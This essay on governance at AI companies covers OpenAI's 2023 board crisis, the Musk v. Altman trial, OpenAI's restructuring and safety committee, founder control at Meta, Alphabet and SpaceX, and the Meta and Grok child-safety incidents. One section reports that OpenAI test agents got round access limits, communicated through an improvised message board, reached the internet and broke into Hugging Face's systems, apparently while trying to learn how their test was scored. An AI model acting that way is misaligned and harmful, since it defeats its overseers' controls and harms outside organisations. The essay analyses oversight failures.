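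The memo had a serious weakness. Most or all of its screenshots and several of its stories came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked them with the other people involved. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he hadn't learned any facts that changed his view.

Some of that first-hand knowledge came out in May 2026, when Musk's suit went to trial. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, but much of the evidence concerned his honesty. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports Murati's complaint that he told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. According to Futurism, she also gave an example that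 bears directly on safety, testifying that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. This was incorrect, and she did not believe he was telling the truth when he said it.

Toner told the jury that the dismissal had no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Altman rejected all of this and called himself honest and trustworthy. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he attributed the trouble with the board to misunderstandings and said he had not been trying to deceive it.

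Musk's lawyer counted four witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Their accounts aren't independent, since much of what the directors knew came from Murati through Sutskever. Murati and Sutskever also now run their own AI companies, but Sutskever had a strong financial reason not to say anything that could damage OpenAI. ABC7 News reports that he put his remaining stake in the company at about $7 billion. The testimony makes it likely that the directors had real grounds to distrust Altman, but it doesn't establish that every story in the memo is true, and the directors had done too little to check.

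Sutskever doubts that choosing a better person would solve much. In his deposition he said that the person in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be someone very good at power, and that choosing among the candidates will be a lot like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

### Why the votes were not enough

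A board has legal power over a chief executive if the law recognises its decision to dismiss him, and practical power if other people then act on that decision. For example, an orchestra's trustees may have an undisputed right to dismiss the conductor. But if the players follow him out and a richer institution offers them all a hall and instruments, the trustees keep their votes and have no orchestra to govern.

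OpenAI's directors were in much the same position. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had wanted to "hang on to the band". Each side's bargaining power depended on what it could do if the talks broke down.

| Party | What it held | What it could do without a deal | What that would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors | The votes to appoint and dismiss | Keep Altman out, find a merger partner, or let the company fail | The organisation that was meant to carry out the mission and, for Sutskever, the value of his shares; the three outsiders held none |
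| The employees | The knowledge of how to build the models | Leave together for Microsoft | Much of the value of their OpenAI shares |
| Microsoft | Computing power, money and rights to OpenAI's technology | Hire Altman and the staff, and continue the work itself | Part of its investment, and some months of disruption |
| Altman | The support of staff and investors | Go to Microsoft, or start a rival | His post, and OpenAI's name and products |

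The employees had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. They would also have lost most of that value by leaving, but they could sign the letter threatening to leave and lose nothing if the board gave in. Each new signature made that more likely. It also made staying less attractive, since those who stayed could be left at a company of about thirty people, down from 770. California, where OpenAI is based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within a day of the dismissal Microsoft had begun planning to take in OpenAI's executives and much of its staff.

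We don't know how many of the signatories would have left. The letter wasn't a secret ballot, and Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But the directors could not find out without risking the company, and losing even half the staff might have ruined it.

The board's last resort was to let OpenAI collapse. Toner's remark about destroying the company caused outrage, but it follows from the board's purpose. If the directors of a safety-minded nonprofit come to believe that their company is endangering the public, they should be willing to close it. Sutskever conceded that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which closing OpenAI would serve the mission, but he was sure that the company was not in them.

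Even in such circumstances, closing OpenAI would probably not have worked:

1. Closing a company protects the public only if the dangerous work stops, or at least slows down a good deal.
2. Microsoft had the computers, the rights to the technology and an offer open to the people who knew how to use it.
3. So the work would have continued, after some delay, at a company whose directors answer to shareholders.

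Nadella made the second point in court. According to Courthouse News, he said of the technology that if OpenAI had collapsed, "It all just doesn't disappear." The directors could dismiss a chief executive and ruin a company, but they had no authority to stop the work once it could move to Microsoft. Only a rule that also bound Microsoft could have given them that authority.

The employees were the most effective check in the affair, and they used their power against the directors, whose job was to put the public first. Employees know things that directors and regulators don't, and a company can't quickly replace hundreds of AI researchers. In another case, they might use the same power to block a reckless release. But nobody appoints them to act for the public, and they own shares that rise in value when the company grows, so it would be unwise to count on them to resist when caution would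 make those shares worth less.

### Did the board blunder, or could no such board have held?

Many people concluded that the directors had handled the firing badly. MacLellan (2023), writing before Altman's return, described a board that had apparently bungled it and then watched public opinion and the staff turn against it. Later evidence mostly supports her. The directors had a 52-page memo but gave the staff only one sentence of explanation. They didn't prepare Microsoft, whose computers the company ran on. Their first interim chief executive worked to bring Altman back, and their second wanted proof that they had not given him. Sutskever misjudged the employees despite having worked with them for years, testifying that he hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and Nadella's description was "amateur city".

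On this view, a competent board could have made Altman's dismissal last by investigating first, letting him respond, finding a successor the staff trusted, and explaining its reasons.

Some of these mistakes were also precautions. The directors had four votes out of six, a majority that had existed only since that year's departures, and one defection would have left them deadlocked. Sutskever had supported removing Toner from the board at some point after October, when she published an article that he thought praised Anthropic at OpenAI's expense. An open investigation would have given Altman weeks to win over one director, or to bring in the investors and staff who later got him reinstated. Sutskever may have been wrong to think that Altman would make the discussions disappear, but the fear wasn't foolish, given how quickly Altman's supporters organised after the dismissal.

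The best evidence that a fuller explanation wouldn't have been enough is that Murati and Sutskever both wanted Altman back within three days. They knew the case against him better than anyone, because Murati had supplied most of it and Sutskever had written it down. Sutskever changed sides despite knowing everything in his own memo, so it's hard to believe that publishing a few pages of it would have kept the other 744 signatories on the board's side.

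This evidence is limited, though. Ortutay and O'Brien report Sutskever's explanation that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. He did not sign out of a new belief that Altman was honest, and the sudden dismissal had put the company in danger. If the board had moved more slowly and prepared better, he and Murati might have held firm and persuaded others to do the same.

Such a board might still prevail in other circumstances. The directors asked several hundred people to risk their jobs and savings over a loss of trust that the board would not explain. A board with proof that the next model was dangerous would have had a much better argument, particularly with employees who had joined OpenAI because they worried about AI, though nobody has tested that case.

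The board's mistakes probably explain why it lost so quickly. A more careful board might have won, but only by persuading the staff to stay and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power. The staff and Microsoft had the most to gain from rapid growth, and the directors' independence from investors was supposed to let them act without the consent of people with such interests. A board can reduce this dependence somewhat in advance, for instance by signing a contract that guarantees computing power during a change of leadership, or by getting to know possible successors. OpenAI's directors did not start looking for a permanent successor until the day they dismissed Altman.

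## OpenAI since 2025: a foundation, a safety committee and two attorneys general

The nonprofit board kept legal control of OpenAI after losing to Altman in 2023, though most of its directors were new. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control by turning the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

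The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. The people a charity exists to help can rarely sue its directors, so American states make the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, responsible for supervising charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it answers to both states. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

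The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in charge, and in May 2025 it agreed. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, after accepting conditions from both.

### Who controls the company now

OpenAI's business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation. Bret Taylor announced the change in OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

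The Foundation controls the company's board through its Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint directors, whatever the size of its stake. It can also remove them. Shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out. If votes matched ownership, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation, and they couldn't have chosen the replacements. Investors would therefore struggle to take over the board, but they could remove a director whom nearly all of them opposed.

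A majority of the company's board can dismiss Altman. If it refuses, the Foundation can replace the board, but it's hard to imagine the Foundation doing so. In September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the company's board kept a chief executive who had misled it about a dangerous model, those nine would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

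The attorneys general saw part of this problem and required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors not sit on the company's board. In September, a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, found that only one director met this condition. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but they joined both boards, and both run companies that buy its products. The coalition counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

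The Foundation also has more to lose than the old nonprofit did. Stopping a profitable model would reduce the value of its endowment. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition worries that this rewards speed. The money would go to charity, not to the directors, but even a selfless director might hesitate to give up billions of dollars for medical research because of a risk that may never materialise.

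### The rule about money, and what the states can enforce

On most matters, the directors of OpenAI Group balance its mission against shareholders' interests, as directors of any Delaware public benefit corporation do. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, which is a much stricter rule than the ordinary law. A director who votes to release a model of doubtful safety because the company needs the revenue is violating its certificate of incorporation.

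The rule is easier to satisfy than it looks, though. A director may sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds the most advanced AI before a less careful rival does, and may therefore vote for the same release. The rule allows this, and the belief is convenient for anyone who also wants the company to grow. The rule's scope is also unclear, because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security. A release with known dangers presumably does, but a budget that leaves too few people to monitor the models might be treated as ordinary business.

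The states' powers mostly concern corporate changes. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. Senior executives must be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. A San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Separately, an attorney general can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, for example by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

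Such a lawsuit could achieve a great deal, but it would probably come after the harm. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to tell Bonta's office about a safety incident when it happens. The office also stated that it was relying solely on information from OpenAI when it accepted the restructuring.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board holds the power to stop a dangerous model. It had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2024, OpenAI had named four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and kept his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former chief lawyer at Sony.

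Kolter, the chair, is the committee's only member who isn't also on the company's board, and the conditions require this only of the chair. He can argue for caution without having a duty to shareholders, but the colleagues he has to persuade also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer.

The committee's clearest power is to halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI's internal safety advisers can only make recommendations. The committee can also review how the company develops models and demand that it reduce a risk. It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The memorandum promises it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. A lawyer could read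 that phrase to cover training, but neither state's conditions expressly mention halting anything other than a release.

As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are told about safety. If management doesn't tell the directors about a problem, he won't hear of it either. The same rights would have helped the directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter only if somebody had told the company's board about it.

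The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not have been his full view of the Foundation's role. But if the committee has no staff of its own, it has to rely on the company's experts to assess their own conclusions.

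At the time of the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit tried to do so and failed. There is also now evidence that the safety committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had led to delays at other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

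The two formal delays are better evidence of the committee's authority than its written powers alone, and few other companies can cite anything similar. But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Because the company complied with the requests, it is also unclear what would happen if Altman refused one a week before a rival's release. OpenAI had not disclosed the delays itself, and the public learned of them because Musk sued.

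### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had let the business overshadow the charity to enrich themselves, and that Microsoft shared the blame. Musk wanted the court to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman from OpenAI's board, so the case might have ousted Altman where the directors had failed in 2023. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for the defendants because Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that he plans to appeal.

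The jury found that the claim came too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity or whether Altman had misled his directors. The judge had kept the danger of human extinction from AI out of the trial.

The verdict therefore doesn't change the weight of the sworn testimony about Altman's honesty. His own best-known answer adds little, since almost any truthful person would have to say the same. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." Musk owns a competitor, so he was not a neutral guardian of the charity either. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that heads of AI companies in general will struggle to present themselves as more principled than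 their rivals.

Musk could sue because he had given OpenAI about $44 million. Most people have no such connection to the company and must rely on the attorneys general. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case in 2025.

### What people at OpenAI knew before the break-ins

While the jury was hearing evidence, OpenAI's agents were getting round the limits on their access to one another. Soon afterwards, they also got round the limits on their access to the internet. In July they broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The table compares what people inside the company knew with what the public knew. The entry for 27 June comes from Not For Private Gain, and most of the others come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

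| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to a security test but advise that stopping it "was not required" | Nothing |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident and makes repairs, and testing resumes | Nothing |
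| 11–12 July | Nobody notices that agents are breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Nobody has yet connected the attack with OpenAI's models | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Nothing new |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

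OpenAI missed three chances to act. A team saw the two most important signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests continue. If the team had been able to stop the tests in May, or had known whom to warn, the July attack might not have happened.

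The decision of 27 June is harder to explain by missing information. The responders knew that a test was causing the suspicious activity, considered stopping it and advised against doing so. They may have had good reasons, as tests of hacking ability are bound to produce activity that looks alarming. But the coalition also quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". People who see many small, harmless escapes may stop treating them as warnings.

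It isn't known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about any of this before the attack. Even if someone had, the committee's clearest power, to halt a release, would have been of little use, because the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee could have demanded changes to the tests only under its broader and less certain authority over development. The attorneys general had negotiated a safeguard for when a model is released to the public, but in 2026 the harm came before any release.

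OpenAI did let outsiders examine the attack. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at its offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test would score them.

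The investigators took no payment, but they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They had far more access than outsiders usually get. They saw more than a thousand unedited records of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

But OpenAI set the dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but they were not asked to find out what managers knew in May or why the tests continued.

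### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. In its August account, it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The company had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's own disclosures strongly suggest the company could have foreseen and prevented the attack.

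OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It went public quickly, within a day of linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, so silence would have been hard to maintain. A week later, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026) reported another victim. In mid-August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the attack had affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Complex investigations take time, but the public heard about the failures of judgement last, when the full technical report of 26 August described the signs missed in May and June.

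Altman said in July that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company later described a two-week halt to some of it, at considerable cost. The halt counts against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, but it was short and came only after a public failure. Management apparently decided when to stop and restart. OpenAI said in July that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its review of the incident, but its August account doesn't describe any part the committee played in those decisions. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing that account.

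OpenAI's most useful reform may be a rule that on-call engineers must pause an activity when the monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The 30-minute rule gives the authority to stop to people who are likely to see the danger first. It also requires them to stop if they are unsure, whereas on 27 June uncertainty seems to have been treated as a reason to carry on. But the rule is internal, so the company's leaders can change it.

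The same is true of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached the Critical level, because the framework did not yet specify the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain found that by September OpenAI had judged Astra, its next flagship model, to be Critical for cyberattacks but had not made the update. OpenAI had announced new protections for Astra and said in August that it would revise the framework. These protections may be good, but a company that writes its safety rules after the dangerous model exists already knows how much each rule would hurt its business.

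### A resignation and a postponed listing

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson was in a good position to compare what the company knew with what it published, so his judgement deserves attention, though outsiders cannot check whether the culture is "broken". His departure also shows how little one employee can do by leaving. A single resignation warns the public but removes a critic from the company, whereas the staff's joint threat to leave in 2023 brought Altman back within days.

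The prospect of a stock market listing adds to the pressure on those who remain. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed to sell shares to the public, and in September Altman said the sale would wait until 2027. For now, the delay means that OpenAI has no daily share price that would fall whenever it held back a model. It also postpones the detailed disclosures that listed companies must make. Those disclosures matter because investors can sue over misleading statements, which makes them one of the few groups with the money and the motive to check what executives say.

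A listing would not necessarily end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it creates most other kinds of shares that vote on directors, and California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice of any change of control. But the memorandum leaves the Foundation's board free to give up its Class N shares. As of September, nine of the ten people who would make that decision were also directors of the company.

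## Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have all sold shares to the public, yet their founders still hold most of the votes through dual-class shares. At all three companies, the founders' special shares carry ten votes each, while the ordinary shares that investors buy carry one vote or, in one class of Alphabet stock, none.

Zuckerberg and Musk also run their companies, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, leave the running of Alphabet to Pichai.

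### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose founders own a fraction *e* of a company's shares, and each of their shares carries *k* votes while everyone else's carries one. For every share in the company, the founders then have *ke* votes and the other owners have 1 − *e*. So:

founders' share of the vote = *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

If the founders own 13% of the shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while all other shares carry one, they hold 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes. With one vote per share, they would hold 13%.

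The formula also gives the smallest stake that keeps control. The founders have a majority of the votes when *ke* > 1 − *e*, or equivalently when *e* > 1 / (*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, they need just over one eleventh of the shares, or about 9%. A founder with that stake bears about 9 cents of every dollar that a bad decision costs shareholders, but can outvote all other shareholders combined.

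Zuckerberg's position is close to the 13% example. He held 60.8% of the votes in April, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The share counts in the same document imply that he owned about 13.5% of the company.

Page holds 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin 25.3% (Alphabet, 2026). Neither has a majority alone, so outside shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed. Alphabet pays its employees in a third class of shares that carry no votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, notes that the company can therefore issue new shares to staff every year without changing the balance of votes.

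Musk has the most control. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its filing before its June 2026 stock market listing, puts his share of the votes after the sale at about 82%. Fortune (2026) described an investors' letter that put his share of the equity at 42%. The formula would give him 88% of the votes for that equity, but it assumes that all of a founder's shares carry ten votes and that nobody else's do. Musk also owns ordinary shares, and a few other people own ten-vote shares. His votes also give him control of xAI, which SpaceX acquired on 2 February 2026.

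| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of votes | Chief executive | What it would take to remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.8% | Zuckerberg | A board vote, after which Zuckerberg could replace the directors |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 52.7% together | Pichai | A board vote, which Page and Brin could reverse if they agreed |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 82% | Musk | A vote of the ten-vote shares, most of which Musk owns |

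### What directors and shareholders can do

Every Meta director except Zuckerberg meets the stock exchange's test of independence, which covers jobs and business ties with the company but not who elected the director. The outside directors also meet without management at each regular board meeting. But Zuckerberg decides who is elected to the board, because he has most of the votes and all twelve seats come up for election every year.

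These directors can still question Zuckerberg, hire their own lawyers, refuse to approve a transaction, or resign and say why. They could even dismiss him, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. But Altman needed the support of the staff and Microsoft to get his job back, whereas Zuckerberg could use his own votes at the next election of directors to choose a board that would reinstate him.

John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor and had missed more of Meta's board meetings than most other directors, won re-election in May 2026 with 82.7% of the votes. *Meta AGM Results*, published in the newsletter corpgov, estimates that he would have received 44.6% without Zuckerberg's shares.

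At SpaceX the directors can do less. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, and that the company will use Nasdaq's exemptions for a "controlled company", which needn't have a majority of independent directors. According to Fortune, only a vote of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and the investors' letter observed that he would have to vote against himself to be removed. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists among his fellow directors SpaceX's own finance chief, several long-standing investors and an executive of Google, one of xAI's main competitors.

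Shareholders who can't win a vote can sometimes sue. Meta's shareholders accused its directors of failing to oversee how Zuckerberg and his former deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, handled users' privacy, and the case settled for $190 million in November 2025. SpaceX has largely ruled this out with bylaws that send most shareholder lawsuits to arbitration or to a Texas business court that opened in 2024. In TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*, the law professor Ann Lipton concludes that in most cases there won't be a lawsuit.

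Outside shareholders have voted against founder control year after year. In May 2026 a proposal to give every Meta share one vote got 26.5% of the vote, but corpgov estimates that it got 85.2% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's. A similar proposal at Alphabet got 31.1% in June, or an estimated 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each. The Alphabet estimate assumes that all owners of ten-vote shares opposed the proposal, so it is too high if some of them abstained or voted in favour. The vote count in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) also gives about 31%. Alphabet's ordinary voting shares carry only 41% of the votes, so the owners of the ten-vote shares could defeat the proposal even if every other shareholder backed it.

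It would be easy to conclude that founders are blocking investors who want safer AI. The other votes suggest otherwise:

| Proposal, 2026 | Official support | Estimated support without the controlling votes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
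| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make a board committee formally responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |

Every proposal about AI or children at these meetings would have failed even without founder control. Some investors may have opposed a proposal because they thought it badly drafted or unnecessary. Alphabet, for instance, argued that it had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, although that committee met only once that year. But the votes give little reason to think that ordinary shareholders would have demanded much more caution than the founders did. Ordinary shareholders did want the power to remove Zuckerberg, but they may mainly want it to protect their money.

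### Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though they forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine, called the passages allowing such conversations an error, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

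Several departments had checked and approved the rules, so it is hard to blame the episode on one man who ignored everybody's advice. But other evidence suggests that Zuckerberg set the direction. In January 2026 Reuters described internal messages from early 2024 that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. The company's head of child safety policy had objected to romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and its head of global safety agreed. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be less restrictive than his staff proposed. In another message, an employee wrote that the safety staff had pushed hard to let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the AI unit's managers had refused, attributing the decision to Zuckerberg.

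Meta replied that the state had selected documents to give a misleading picture, and that Zuckerberg had said explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. The messages are partly second-hand, since employees were reporting what they understood he had decided, but those employees were trying to carry out his decisions. At least two people responsible for children's safety had warned against part of the plan, but they could not appeal to anyone with the power to overrule him.

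Meta made the changes after outsiders learned of the rules. A US senator opened an investigation the day after the first Reuters article, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies warning them about harm to children. By the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide and self-harm with them. In October it announced parental controls, which its safety staff had apparently requested a year and a half earlier. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

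Meta's directors may have pressed for some of this in private. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, wrote in his April 2026 letter to shareholders that the board had overseen the company's work on young people's safety. He gave no example of a decision the board had changed.

Governments can also fine companies for harm to children, even a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders. According to ICCR (2026), an investor coalition that campaigns on corporate responsibility, the European Commission preliminarily found in April 2026 that Facebook and Instagram were failing to keep out children under 13. The finding concerns the two platforms, not the chatbots specifically. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

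### The release and correction of Grok

Musk complained in June 2025 that Grok relied too heavily on the mainstream media and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI instructed the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on Musk's social network X.

xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised four days later, blaming an update that had been running for about 16 hours. A Turkish court had by then ordered a block on some of Grok's content. But the main pressure was probably embarrassment, as everyone on X could see the posts. The company could correct the fault quickly because few people had to agree. It also released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, so the incident doesn't seem to have delayed anything.

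The next failure lasted longer. It began in late December 2025, when users started asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, so the figures are rough, but nobody seriously disputes that there were a great many images.

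Musk first joked about the trend and accused critics of looking for an excuse to censor X. He also warned that users who made illegal images would face consequences, which put the responsibility on them rather than on the company that released the tool. CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left, and cited an unnamed source who said Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok's image generator. One anonymous source is weak evidence of what Musk told his staff, so his public posts are a better guide to his attitude.

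On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers, and the British prime minister's office complained that this merely turned the abuse into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and California's attorney general later opened another. On 14 January X said it would stop all users from editing images of real people in this way.

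At the time, xAI was a private company under Musk's control, so no public shareholder could have intervened. Public investors have had a stake in it only since SpaceX listed in June, and they can't outvote him either. xAI changed the product because it risked prosecution and the loss of whole countries as markets.

At both Meta and xAI, the person who favoured looser rules could not lose his job over them, and the objections that had an effect came from outside the company. These cases don't prove that founder control causes harmful releases. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, and Altman does not have voting control of OpenAI. Outside pressure works tolerably well for harms that journalists and users can see and that a company can stop by changing a rule. It would work much less well for a dangerous model inside the company, or for a mistake that nobody could reverse.

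### DeepMind's bid for independence

Founders with this much power could choose to give some of it away. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders asked Google's leaders to do so when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google promised an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Google never disclosed who sat on the board.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure inside Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they wanted one like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and Hassabis told his staff that spring that the talks were over. An internal review council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

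Google had reasons to refuse. It had paid for DeepMind and covered its losses for years, and its shareholders could reasonably ask why it should fund research it might not be allowed to use. DeepMind's founders had foreseen the problem of having a single owner and had a remedy in mind, but they could not insist on it once they had sold the company. Two years after refusing, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and made the combined unit central to its products.

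It is unclear how much the separate structure would have achieved, because DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers, much as OpenAI's nonprofit board needed Microsoft's.

### Google's ethics council of 2019

Google tried a weaker form of outside advice in March 2019, when it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but it could not stop a project.

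The council never met. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned within days. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

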